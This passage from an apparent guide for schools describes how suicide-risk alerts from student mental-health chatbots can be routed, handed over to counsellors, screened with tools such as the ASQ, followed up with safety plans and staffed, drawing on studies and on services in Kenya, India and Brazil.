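| Red messages that got a moderator's reply | 75.8% | 65.5% | 80.1% |

Replies to crisis messages came five times as fast by the end, but the software doesn't account for all of that improvement. New volunteers joined around the time of the training, and the number of active moderators predicted reply speed better than anything else the researchers measured. The largest drop in reply time came before those volunteers arrived, which suggests the software helped, but that evidence is based on only 30 answered crisis messages. The paper is also inconsistent: according to its abstract, the software made no significant difference to the speed of crisis replies once moderator and forum activity are taken into account, but according to its results section,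 it did. The software probably helped, but nobody can separate the size of its effect from that of the extra people.

The share of crisis messages that got a reply barely changed, and almost one in five never got one from a moderator. Some of these may have been harmless, because the software that labeled them made mistakes, and other members may have answered some of the rest. But an average response time leaves out messages that nobody answered, so a school should track the share of alerts that someone claims as well as the response time.

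Moderators answered a smaller share of red messages after the launch, and the share recovered only once they had learned to use the software. Milne and colleagues suggest that the drop may have happened because moderators were unfamiliar with the system and had not been trained, which is a reason to provide training before introducing one.

They also worried that moderators would come to rely on the list and stop looking for danger elsewhere, which might make a message the software had mislabelled less likely to get attention than before. As a safeguard, they let ordinary forum members add urgent messages to the list. A school could similarly let teachers and friends report worries to the queue that receives the chatbot's alerts.

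### What the alert should contain

A counsellor who opens an alert at 9 p.m. has to decide within a minute or two whom to phone. This is what she might need to see about the girl:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Her words, with the time | 9.02 p.m.: "I don't want to be alive" |
| Estimated level and the reason | Urgent: a wish to be dead, and no answer when the chatbot asked about a plan |
| Earlier alerts | One in March about self-harm; the counsellor spoke to her father |
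| Contact details | Her mobile, her address and two guardians, with the date someone last checked the numbers |
| What the chatbot has told her | The counsellor will see her answers; nothing yet about a call home |
| What she is doing now | Still in the chat; has not called a helpline |

The user's own words belong at the top of the notification because the assigned risk level may be wrong. In the case that Alongside marked "Risk Level: None", a counsellor could have overruled the label immediately if she had read the user's statement first. The notification should also give the reason for the level, such as "no answer about a plan", because a clinician who sees only "Urgent" knows to hurry but not what to ask.

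A clinician who can't see a student's earlier alerts can't tell whether a new alert is a first disclosure or the fourth that month. The maker of the chatbot in Putnam County does not break down its count of severe alerts by student.

Contact details usually come from the school's records, which a parent may have filled in years ago. The alert should show any note against phoning a particular adult, because a student who has disclosed abuse at home could suffer for it if the counsellor calls the wrong parent. Parents may also ignore an unknown number late at night. Common Sense Media reports that when Sonar phones a guardian, it encourages them to save a direct number for questions afterwards. A school could give every family its alert number at enrolment.

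The counsellor needs to know what the chatbot has told the student so that she doesn't unknowingly break a promise it made. If the student believes that only the counsellor will see her answers, a call to her parents may feel like a betrayal, and the counsellor may want to speak to her first. It also helps the counsellor to know what the student has already done. In one of Common Sense Media's tests of Alongside, the simulated student had called the 988 crisis line and confirmed an intent to self-harm before the chatbot finished its questions. A counsellor who didn't know about the call might waste her first minutes urging the student to make it.

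### The whole transcript or only the answers

Alongside sends school staff only the student's answers to its fixed questions. The whole transcript would give them more to judge by, because a student might answer "no" to every question after telling the chatbot that she had given away her guitar and stopped revising. The transcript would also let a counsellor quickly recognise many false alarms, such as "I'm dead" written in response to a joke.

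The main objection to sending the whole transcript is what else it contains. The girl may have written about her parents' marriage or a friend's pregnancy before the sentence that raised the alert. Common Sense Media warns that some American states require school staff to notify parents when a student discloses their sexual or gender identity to a counsellor. In those states, a transcript sent because of a remark about suicide could force a counsellor to out the student to a hostile family the same night. Students who learn that one worrying sentence lets the school read everything they wrote may stop writing about anything important. A long transcript is also slow to read on a phone, and the important line may be near the bottom.

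A sensible compromise is to send the answers with the exact message that triggered the alert and the few messages that explain it. When the software detects a pattern across an evening, as with the guitar, it should quote each message in the pattern. The rest of the chat stays closed unless the responsible clinician states a reason for opening it, and the system records that she did. The chatbot must explain this rule to students before they begin. It must also tell a student which messages it is sending, because Alongside's current wording promises that the earlier chat stays private, which would no longer be true.

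### How notification fails

If a system logs only that it sent an alert, every failure below will look like a success. A log that also records when someone opened the alert, claimed it and made contact can distinguish these failures.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees the alert | A time sent, but no time opened |
| People see it and nobody claims it | Several people opened it, with no name against it |
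| The contact details are wrong | A prompt claim, then a long gap or several failed calls |
| The school is on holiday | Unclaimed alerts bunch on dates when the school was closed |
| Staff have muted the channel | One person's response times lengthen, then her claims stop |

Muting the alert channel is the hardest notification failure to notice, because it happens gradually and nobody announces it. It is often a reasonable response to too many false alarms. People told to unmute the channel will mute it again unless the school also raises the alert threshold or moves less urgent alerts to a quieter channel.

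### A monthly drill

Common Sense Media advises schools to ask vendors for evidence that they have tested their escalation protocols. The school also has to run its own test, because a vendor's test cannot show that a particular counsellor's phone rings at night. One person, such as a deputy head, can run the school's test in an evening.

1. Set up a permanent fictional student, with an account on the chatbot and an entry in the school's contact records. The guardian's number is the organiser's own phone. Agree the arrangement with the vendor and with any crisis service that takes the school's alerts.
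2. On a date that the people on duty do not know, log in as this student and type a disclosure that the detector reliably flags.
3. Make the first text and phone call look exactly like real ones. The details behind the link should say that this is a drill and that the clinician should claim the alert and phone the guardian but nobody else. That way no one sends the police to an invented address.
4. Write down when the alert went out, when someone opened it, when someone claimed it, and when the organiser's phone rang.
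5. Every other month, secretly ask the first person on duty to ignore the alert. The second person's phone should ring five minutes later.
6. In the same week, during ordinary hours, phone twenty randomly chosen families to check their numbers. If one number in ten is wrong, this has about an 88% chance of finding at least one.
7. Repair whatever failed and repeat the drill within a week.

Over a year, the drills should include a weekend, a school holiday and a time after midnight if students can use the chatbot then. The organiser should rotate the drills so that everyone who takes alerts has to answer one, because nobody will notice that one person has muted the channel if a colleague is covering for her.

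The drill is good for finding a constant fault, such as a dead number or a forgotten password, but it gives little information about how often an otherwise working system fails. Ten drills in a row without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in four, so the school also needs the times from its real alerts, including those nobody claimed.

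## Handing over the conversation and the care

Once a counsellor has claimed an alert, she has to take over both the conversation and responsibility for the student's safety. The student may have only the chatbot to talk to until the counsellor makes contact.

### What the chatbot does while the student waits

Developers have often neglected this step. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that most of the procedures for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped.

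After a disclosure, a chatbot can carry on as before, end the session, or narrow the conversation to the student's safety. Carrying on is risky because a language model that recognises a crisis may still reply badly. One chatbot in the review switched from ChatGPT to prewritten messages about crisis lines whenever it detected signs of suicide or self-harm. Prewritten messages prevent harmful improvised replies, but a student who gets the same phone number three times will probably close the app.

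Ending the session leaves the user alone just after she has admitted something frightening. She may conclude that being honest ended the conversation and say less next time.

Human moderators tend to narrow the conversation instead. At Supportiv, moderators shared crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after their last safety question, mostly because they and other members were still talking with the user and calming them down. Shukla and colleagues did not track how users in active danger felt after leaving the chat for those resources, so we don't know whether the extra minutes helped.

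A school's chatbot could write: "Thank you for telling me. I'm trying to reach Ms Reyes, the counsellor on duty. Have you taken anything or hurt yourself tonight?" It should then ask whether anyone is at home, give the crisis line and emergency number, and say which messages the counsellor will see. Clinicians should write these messages in advance, in every language the students use. When Ms Reyes claims the alert, the chatbot can tell the student which number she will call from, because many teenagers ignore calls from unknown numbers. The chat stays open until she confirms that she has reached the student.

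Even a clear notice may not prepare people for a clinician's call. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested a procedure for Sona, an American chatbot, with adult users. The app notified users beforehand that a clinician might phone and repeated the notice when someone reported suicidal thoughts. In seven interviews, people appreciated the contact but were often surprised by it, including some who remembered the notice. One suggested putting the notice on a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, and another wanted an estimate of the wait.

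Sona's software checks a conversation for danger only after it ends, so the chatbot cannot keep talking with the user until a clinician arrives. A school that wants a warm handover needs software that detects danger during the chat.

### The first call and the screening questions

The counsellor says who she is and why she is calling. She asks the student where she is, whether she can talk freely, and whether she has taken anything or hurt herself. If the student has done either, the counsellor calls an ambulance before asking anything else.

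Otherwise, she can use the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), a short test for patients aged 10 to 21.

| Question | What it asks about |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead, in the past few weeks |
| 2 | Feeling that she or her family would be better off if she were dead, in the past few weeks |
| 3 | Thoughts of killing herself, in the past week |
| 4 | Any past suicide attempt, and if so how and when |
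| 5, after any yes | Thoughts of killing herself right now |

The result is negative if the student clearly answers no to all of the first four questions. A yes to any of them, or a refusal to answer one, makes it positive. A yes to the fifth makes it "acute positive", and someone should then stay with the student until a clinician has fully assessed her. A student with a positive result who answers no to the fifth still needs a brief assessment during the same call. The second question is useful after a chatbot alert because it directly addresses something students often only hint at.

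The ASQ is good at finding young people who are having suicidal thoughts. According to *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, the ASQ's developers tested 17 candidate questions against a longer questionnaire, and the final test had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88%. It is weaker at predicting what happens later. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* cites two studies from one emergency department, in which the ASQ had flagged 77% and 67% of the young patients who later returned for a suicide-related reason.

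A negative result is also less reliable after an alert than in a hospital's general screening. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, a paper about young patients who conceal past attempts, cites a finding that 99.7% of negative results are correct. Given the test's accuracy, that implies only about 8% of the patients had serious suicidal thoughts. If a third of the students a counsellor phones have such thoughts, about 1 negative result in 60 will be wrong, even if students answer as honestly by phone as patients do in a hospital.

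Answers to suicide screening questions asked by phone may not be reliable. In the first phase of the Sona study, 22 adults who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the app's questionnaire took the ASQ by phone, and 15 of them answered no to all four questions. The questionnaire may have flagged people who were never suicidal, or some people may not have wanted to tell a stranger, and a teenager whose brother is listening has even more reason to say no.

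The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is more detailed. It covers the severity of suicidal thoughts, from a wish to be dead to a plan with intent, and their intensity, including how often they come and whether the student can control them. It also covers suicidal behaviour, including preparations and abandoned attempts, and the physical harm done by any attempt. This helps a counsellor tell whether a student has only thought about taking tablets or has already counted them out. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists both the ASQ and the Columbia scale as validated screening tools. However, an emergency department is very different from an evening phone call, and the Sona study, which used the ASQ by phone, enrolled only adults.

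Neither tool should decide by itself who gets help. Recent clinical guidelines advise against using risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm in young people, according to *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People*. The guidelines recommend fully assessing the young person's situation and working with them to make a safety plan.

### The safety plan

The most common form is the Stanley-Brown safety plan. The counsellor and the student fill in six steps together, in her own words:

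1. Warning signs that a crisis is starting, such as the thought "I can't do this anymore".
2. Things she can do alone to get through it, such as taking a shower or walking the dog.
3. People and places that distract her. She does not have to tell them why she has come.
4. Adults she would tell that she is in crisis.
5. Professionals and services she would contact, including a crisis line and somewhere open at night.
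6. Changes that make her surroundings safer.

The last step is to make it harder for her to reach anything she might use to kill herself, because a suicidal crisis may pass within hours. If she is having suicidal thoughts now, the counsellor asks which means she has considered. If she is not, Foster and colleagues advise against asking her to imagine what she would use, but they advise asking every patient about guns, since nearly 90% of suicidal acts with a firearm are fatal.

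Hiding a gun is not enough. In one study that Foster and colleagues cite, some caregivers thought their children did not know where the household guns were, but 40% of those children did. The family can store guns outside the home, or lock them up unloaded with the ammunition locked away separately. For medicines, parents can throw out what nobody needs, keep few pills in each bottle and lock up the rest, including those sold without a prescription. The plan should include the name of the adult who will do this and how long the restrictions will last.

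Among adults, safety planning is associated with 43% less suicidal behaviour, counting attempts and deaths together. The evidence for adolescents is much weaker. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found ten studies, all American, and could pool results from five. Adolescents with a plan were about as likely to attempt suicide as those without one, but the margin of error ran from an 88% reduction in risk to a ninefold increase, so the studies could not have detected even a large benefit. Some of the comparison groups had received parts of a safety plan.

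Involving parents may help. In one trial, 92% of young emergency patients received follow-up care after a crisis session with their families that included safety planning, compared with 76% after usual care. *Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts* linked parents' perception of the safety plan to less self-injury, but not to fewer suicidal thoughts. A safety plan is quick to make and reasonable to offer, but the student still needs treatment.

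Some teenagers may prefer to make the plan by text. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) says that young people often avoid in-person help, partly because they fear that asking for help will automatically involve their caregivers. Allan, Khazem and colleagues randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three single sessions, one of which used a chat-based version of a similar plan (*Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*). A trial of that size can show whether teenagers will finish such a session, but not whether it prevents suicide attempts.

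### Deciding who else must act tonight

A parent is usually the first person to involve, because someone at home has to lock away anything the student could use for self-harm and stay nearby. The main exception is when a parent may be the danger, and confidentiality rules may create others. The counsellor should tell the student before calling the parent, and let the student choose how to word the news.

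The student should go to an emergency department if she has hurt herself, says she will act tonight, or cannot agree on any way to stay safe. She may also need to go if no suitable adult can stay with her. If the nearest hospital is hours away, the counsellor can phone a clinician there to ask whether she should make the journey.

A welfare check is for when nobody can confirm that a student is safe and the danger is too serious to wait until morning. The counsellor should ask for a mental health crisis team if the area has one, and for the police only if nobody else can get there in time.

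A school counsellor should not have to make these decisions alone. In Sona's procedure for acute cases, one clinician keeps the person on the phone while a colleague calls the emergency contact. At krisenchat, a German text counselling service for young people, volunteer counsellors with a background in health or social work can phone a team of doctors, psychotherapists and other professionals at any hour, according to *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*. A school with one counsellor could arrange similar backup.

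### One evening, minute by minute

In this invented example, Lena, who is 14, writes to her school's chatbot at 19:00 that she keeps thinking about taking the tablets in the bathroom. At 19:01, the system phones Ms Reyes, and the chatbot asks Lena whether she has taken anything. She writes that she hasn't. Ms Reyes claims the alert at 19:03, and the chatbot tells Lena who is about to call. Lena's phone rings at 19:05.

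| Time | Lena answers | Lena does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| 19:05 | She is in her bedroom, has taken nothing and can talk | Ms Reyes sends a text asking her to call or reply, and the chatbot shows the same message |
| 19:08 | She answers yes to ASQ questions 1 and 3, and no to question 5 | Ms Reyes phones Lena again, then her mother, and reaches neither |
| 19:12 | Ms Reyes asks about plans, past attempts and home. Lena says she does not mean to take the tablets tonight | A colleague joins. She tries Lena's father and then an aunt, while Ms Reyes keeps trying Lena and her mother |
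| 19:20 | They agree what to tell her mother, who comes to the phone | The aunt answers but lives an hour away. She asks a neighbour to knock |
| 19:25 | Her mother locks up the tablets while Ms Reyes waits | Nobody comes to the door. The local crisis team cannot arrive for two hours, so Ms Reyes requests a welfare check through the emergency number |
| 19:30 | Lena and Ms Reyes write the safety plan, and her mother joins for the last step | Ms Reyes texts Lena and her mother that someone is coming to see whether Lena is all right |
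| 19:50 | They agree on a call at 21:30 and a meeting before school | Lena's mother phones from a supermarket, where Lena is with her. Ms Reyes cancels the check and speaks to Lena |

If Lena had answered yes to question 5, the colleague would have phoned Lena's mother, who would probably have taken her to hospital, while Ms Reyes stayed on the line. If Lena had written that she had swallowed tablets, Ms Reyes would have sent an ambulance to her address at 19:03. Twenty minutes of phone calls was reasonable only because Lena had written that she hadn't taken anything.

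### When nobody answers

In the Sona study, clinicians reached fewer than half of the people who triggered alerts, so a school should expect unanswered calls. Calling again is worthwhile. In *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians phoned American sailors who had given worrying survey answers. They reached 18 of 55 on the first attempt, 11 of the 36 they tried again, and 9 of the remaining 25 on the third attempt, about a third each time.

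In the same paper's study of veterans, clinicians never reached the person in 36 of 125 cases, and in 30 of those they tried only once. Sometimes they had good reason to stop, such as new information that the person was not in urgent danger. Neither study included children.

Texts reach some people who ignore calls. In the second phase of the Sona study, 58 of the 98 successful contacts were by phone call, 28 by text and 5 by email. A text should not mention suicide, because a friend or brother may be holding the phone.

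The chatbot itself may be the best way to reach a student whom clinicians haven't been able to contact. In the study's first phase, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached came back for at least one more conversation with Sona. Coming back doesn't prove that a student is safe, but a clinician could leave a message at the top of her next chat asking whether she would prefer to text.

Schools should collect emergency contacts at enrolment. One Sona user was uneasy about giving contacts' phone numbers to a stranger who called unexpectedly, and a frightened teenager may refuse. The contacts should include someone who lives close enough to get to the student's home quickly.

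Police can find a student in time, but a visit from them can also do harm. Officers may handcuff her or take her away in front of the neighbours, and in the United States police have killed people during welfare checks. In countries where attempted suicide is still a crime, the call may expose her to prosecution. Fear of the police also keeps people from asking for help, as the Koko trial below found. If a visit is unavoidable, the counsellor should ask for officers trained in mental health and tell the dispatcher Lena's age, what she wrote, and whether there are weapons in the house. She should stay available by phone until somebody has seen Lena.

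### Whether people follow a referral

The best-known test of referrals from an app took place in 2017 on Koko, an anonymous peer-support service used mostly by young people. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. The app showed all of them a list of crisis services. It also asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use one, and only about 22% said "very likely".

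The others in that half could pick a reason and read a short reply to it. The most common reasons were wanting "just" to chat (53%) and not wanting the police called (43%). The reply about the police was that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

About 11 hours later, 49% of the users in this half said they had used a crisis service, compared with 40% of the others. Only 41% of all users answered the follow-up. If everyone who did not answer had not used a crisis service, the figures would be 21% and 16%. Nobody checked the users' reports, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. The messages may have helped a little, but many users still did not contact anyone after getting them.

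A Dutch trial of a similar message found no increase in immediate helpline use. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a tailored message on people aged 16 and over who had severe suicidal thoughts and little interest in calling. Of those who finished, 33% clicked through to the helpline after the tailored message and 36% after a general one. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to call later.

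Before the trial, fewer than 10% of people who took the helpline's self-test went on to its contact page. The trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of each group chose the helpline. An obvious button at the right moment may matter more than a persuasive message, although people who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to click.

Repeating the offer may not help either. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) sent a similar tool 221 times to 36 adults who had reported some intent to kill themselves. The adults responded to it 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards.

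Referrals from humans often fail too. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a study of suicidal callers who were given a new referral. Two to four weeks later, only 35% had made or kept an appointment. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* summarises a later study in which 44% of referred callers had used mental health care. A counsellor should therefore book the appointment while the student is on the phone, and check afterwards that she went.

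### After the first night

The chatbot should return to ordinary conversation only after the responsible clinician has spoken to the student and agreed to it. If nobody has reached the student, the chatbot should stay open for safety questions and messages from the clinician, because shutting the student out would remove a channel she may still use.

The chatbot also needs a short record of the alert, the safety plan, the next appointment and the clinician's name. This record must not be erased if the student later says "I was only joking". In Wysa, a single denial was enough to erase it. The record also should not raise a new alert every time the student opens the app. Sona's software can read summaries of earlier conversations, but it raises an alert only if the current conversation also contains evidence of danger. The student should be able to see what the chatbot remembers.

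Only a clinician should close the case. Sona's system kept reminding clinicians until they recorded an outcome, and all 365 alerts in the study had one. But clinicians never spoke or exchanged messages with most of the people the alerts concerned. A school should record "tried to reach her" separately from "another professional has taken over", and close the case only after the second. The danger may last beyond the first week. About half of the Sona users who reported thoughts of death or self-harm at the start and answered again 30 days later still had them.

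For students who already have a therapist, the handover can be a phone call the next morning. Others will go on a waiting list. A referral letter does not transfer responsibility, so if the first appointment is four months away, nobody is responsible for the student until then unless the counsellor stays in charge. A ten-minute call every week would take the counsellor just under three hours over the four months. In each call, the counsellor can ask about suicidal thoughts, update the safety plan and check that the tablets are still locked up. If the student gets worse, the counsellor can ask the clinic to see her sooner. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review, found that safety planning seemed to work better with follow-up calls and coordinated referrals than on its own.

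The counsellor could also offer a single-session intervention, a structured meeting designed to be useful even if the person never returns. Northwestern University's *single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025) describes a survey of 24 systematic reviews, 83% of which found a benefit for at least one outcome, such as depression, anxiety or eating problems. Suicide attempts were not among the outcomes listed, so a student who has a session should still get her weekly call and keep her place on the waiting list.

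## Staffing the response where clinicians are few

In the invented example above, Ms Reyes spent about 50 minutes on Lena's case and still had a call to make at 21:30. The invented district gets 117 alerts a month, about two-thirds of them false, and someone has to deal with each one.

### Workload and coverage

If an alert takes 45 minutes on average, including phone calls and notes, the 117 alerts would take about 88 hours a month (117 × 0.75). Staff could average 45 minutes by spending 20 minutes on each of the 79 false alerts and just over an hour and a half on each of the 38 correct ones. Someone on a 40-hour week works about 173 hours a month, so the alerts would take up roughly half a full-time post.

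Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes far more staff time than handling the alerts. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours per employee this requires 168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time posts, or about 4.7 if each employee is away six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training. The person on duty would spend only 12% of the time on alerts.

Even so, she may be busy when the next alert arrives. Suppose half the alerts come in 120 evening hours a month, or four hours a night. They bring about 44 hours of work, so a single responder is busy 44 / 120 of the time, or 37%. If alerts arrive at random, about 37% of them arrive while she is dealing with another one, and those have to wait. With two responders, the share that waits is:

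a² / (2 + a)

Here *a* is the hours of work that arrive per hour, which is 0.37, so about 6% of alerts wait.

This is the two-person case of the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. It assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and stay in the queue until someone is free. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. With an average of 45 minutes, about one case in five would take less than ten minutes and one in 14 would take more than two hours. That seems reasonable for alerts that include both jokes and emergencies.

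The same formula shows what happens in the evening if five districts of this size share a team:

| Who shares the team | Responders on duty | Alerts that wait | Average delay for those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One district | 1 | 37% | 71 minutes |
| One district | 2 | 6% | 28 minutes |
| Five districts | 3 | 37% | 38 minutes |
| Five districts | 4 | 13% | 21 minutes |
| Five districts | 5 | 4% | 14 minutes |

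When five districts each have their own responder, 37% of alerts wait. If the same five people work as one team, only 4% wait, because a free responder in one district can take an alert from another.

Sharing also cuts the cost. A team with one person on duty at all hours and three more in the evening takes about 6.3 posts before allowing for leave, or 1.3 per district instead of the 4.2 each would need alone. Suppose each district has 4,000 students and a post costs $80,000 a year, both invented figures. Round-the-clock cover would cost a district $84 per student alone and $25 as part of the group. Even the shared team would cost more than twice the $10 or so that Alongside charges for its software. Outside the evening, about 36% of the group's alerts would still have to wait, unless school counsellors took those that came during the school day.

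Because the delay averages 71 minutes, a responder working alone should interrupt a less serious case when an urgent alert arrives. If she does, and if 15 of the 117 alerts are urgent and half of those come in the evening, she would already be busy with another urgent case for only about 5% of urgent alerts. If urgent cases take two hours each, that share rises to one in eight.

Real alerts also come in clusters. When a student dies, several of her friends may write to the chatbot on the same night, and the formula would underestimate how long they wait. A school needs a list of extra people it can call in on such a night.

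### Who can respond

A district with few clinicians can divide the work between them and coaches. A coach can find out where the student is and whether she has hurt herself, ask the screening questions, and reach a parent by phone. A clinician then decides how serious the danger is. If coaches settle two-thirds of the alerts and a clinician spends 45 minutes on each of the others, the clinician's work falls from 88 hours a month to about 29.

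The table suggests a division of labour. The training given for coaches is what Sonar requires.

| Responder | Training | Supervision | What to leave to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed clinician | A professional degree, supervised practice and a licence | Regular case discussions with a colleague | Medical emergencies |
| School counsellor | A counselling qualification and practice in suicide risk assessment | A clinician she can phone during a case | Long-term treatment |
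| Trained coach | A degree in a related field and 40 to 60 hours of preparation | A clinician who follows the conversations and can take over | Deciding that a student at risk is safe |
| Lay counsellor | A course with simulated cases, and shifts beside someone experienced | A clinician on call during every shift, and regular meetings | Any risk assessment, and follow-up after the first contact |

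Lay counsellors are people without a professional qualification who have trained for this work. Pode Falar ("you can talk"), a Brazilian text service for people aged 13 to 24, relies on university students. According to Moreira and Oliveira (2026), in *Suicídio, adolescência e juventude*, students must complete at least one of the service's three yearly training cycles before they start answering. Supervisors, who are university teachers or senior staff from mental health organisations, meet the students in person at least every two weeks to discuss cases and how the students are coping.

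One unit, in the state of Espírito Santo, goes further by having supervisors available to help during a conversation as well as in weekly supervision, as Silva, Ceotto and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ensaio sobre uma experiência de formação de atendentes na Rede Pode Falar*. Help during the conversation matters because a weekly meeting can improve a student's work but comes too late for the person she is talking to now. All four writers work in the unit as supervisors or attendants, and they do not test whether the training works.

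Silva and colleagues also distinguish a crisis line, which runs day and night, from a "warmline", which offers emotional support before a crisis and can keep limited hours. They consider Pode Falar closer to a warmline, but people in intense distress also use it. A school that recruits volunteers for friendly conversation should expect people in intense distress to come to them too, and train the volunteers to respond to disclosures before their first shift.

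### The strain of being on call

A district that can't afford 4.2 posts may ask its counsellors to take turns answering alerts from home. At the invented district's rate, the counsellor on call would get about two alerts in a typical evening, adding an hour and a half of work to a full day at school. About one evening in seven would have no alerts.

If only urgent alerts rang her phone and the others waited until morning, nearly four evenings in five would pass without a call, but she would still have to keep the phone nearby all evening. A school should pay her for these hours whether or not the phone rings, and give her the next morning off after a long call. Someone should also talk through a frightening case with her, even if the student turned out to be safe.

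The size of the rota also matters. If two counsellors share the evenings, each is on call 15 times a month, and if one resigns, the other's load doubles. With six counsellors, each would be on call five times. A small school usually has to share a rota with other schools to make it that large.

### When nobody is on duty

Some schools won't be able to staff every hour even by sharing. The simplest answer is to close the chatbot when nobody can respond. Pode Falar opens only on set days and at set times. A service that closes will miss some of the students it is most meant to reach, since many write late at night, and some will open ChatGPT instead. But closing avoids leading students to believe that an adult at school will read what they write.

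The school can instead suspend open chat and leave the breathing exercises, articles and appointment requests available. This works only if it also closes every text box, because a student can type a disclosure into a mood diary or an appointment form as easily as into a chat.

A third option is to keep the chat open and send urgent cases to a national line. The school should first check that the line is open at that hour, accepts minors and text messages, and has staff who speak the students' languages. The line's staff will know only what the student tells them, and they may have nobody to send. The alert should therefore also go to a counsellor who phones the student first thing in the morning, and the chatbot should tell the student that nobody from school will see the alert before then.

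A maternal health service in Kenya set up a more direct arrangement for the night. In Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story*, a pregnant woman texts that she is bleeding. The automated reply tells her to go to hospital and asks whether she would like an ambulance. When she answers yes, the system sends her details to a dispatch team at an emergency transport company. Bleeding in pregnancy has a standard response, but when a girl writes that she does not want to be alive, someone has to find out whether she needs a conversation, a parent or an ambulance.

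### Deployments in poorer countries

That Kenyan service, PROMPTS, is the best-documented case in a poorer country of software passing difficult messages to a small staff. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, uses it to text advice to pregnant women and new mothers and to take their questions. Software sorts the questions by topic and urgency, answers the routine ones and passes the others to a help desk.

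Jacaranda's desk started with one agent who answered up to 100 questions a day, according to AWS, whose cloud services Jacaranda uses. Hamilton later reported in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* that the service was receiving 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. Software answered about 70% of them, and the rest went to about a dozen agents, all trained nurses. The whole service cost 74 cents per mother. Hamilton wrote for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds part of the work.

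These figures imply that each nurse handles about 275 questions a day even if all twelve work every day, which leaves less than two minutes per question in an eight-hour shift. That may be enough to check a prepared answer about swollen feet. Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* reports that in urgent cases the software drafts a reply, but the help desk decides whether to send it or phone the woman and refer her to a hospital. The desk phones again two days after her treatment. If each question that reached the nurses took 45 minutes, like the alerts in the invented district, Jacaranda would need more than 300 people on shift each day.

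A better sorting model reduces such a load only a little. iAfrica reports that one called TRIM-AI cut the agents' workload by 12%, roughly the work of one or two of the dozen nurses.

Descriptions of the help desk's hours differ. Citing earlier publications, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* that clinical agents work around the clock and answer high-priority messages within a minute. Jacaranda says agents handle these messages by day and automated replies go out at night. The practice may have changed. Anyone who wants to copy the desk would need to find out who, if anyone, answers urgent messages at night.

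Vatsa and colleagues ran a randomised trial of PROMPTS at 40 Kenyan health facilities, with 6,139 women. Women at facilities that offered the service knew slightly more about pregnancy, prepared better for birth and sought more routine care. The trial found no clear effect on whether they sought care for danger signs, the outcome closest to escalation, with a plausible range from no effect to a small improvement. These results rely on women's reports of their own behaviour. The trial also tested the whole service, including its reminders, so it can't show what the nurses added. Even with a fast reply, women may still face a long journey to care. One woman in Hamilton's account lived two hours from the nearest hospital by public transport.

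In India, nurses at the nonprofit Noora Health answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly about mothers and newborns. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that picks out emergencies for them. A language model translates each message and extracts the symptoms, and rules written by clinicians determine whether they amount to an emergency. The software has flagged 18.7% of messages since its launch, which would be about 300 a day at the current volume.

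This system found 81% of the emergencies in test messages, compared with 57% for the one it replaced, mainly because clinicians had written down their previously unwritten rules. In use, its false alarm rate is 17.8%, but that figure relies on corrections nurses make as they work, and Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes. The shortage of clinicians also limited the testing, because only the organisation's own clinicians could label the test messages and they had time to label just 769.

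Pode Falar is closer to a school's service because young people write to it about their distress. Its chatbot, Ariel, explains the privacy rules, asks for a few details such as age and home state, and then passes every user to a human attendant. The service therefore has no alert threshold and no detector that could miss someone, but attendants have to conduct every conversation.

The network has about 2,000 conversations a week, according to SB24Horas, a Brazilian news site. If they last 24 minutes on average, as conversations do on Gaggle's human-staffed support line, they take 800 hours a week, or 20 full-time posts. Moreira and Oliveira say money is the network's main difficulty and limits both the number of attendants and the opening hours. There seem to be no public figures for how many attendants are on duty or how long users wait.

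A few users can create much of the work. Moreira and Oliveira read every conversation with 119 users who had talked about suicidal thoughts or attempts over a year. Half of these users got in touch no more than twice, but three did so more than 100 times each, making 424 of the 1,484 contacts. These three probably spoke to many attendants, since the service offers one-off support and assigns whoever is free. A school could do better by giving such a student a regular appointment with one responsible clinician.

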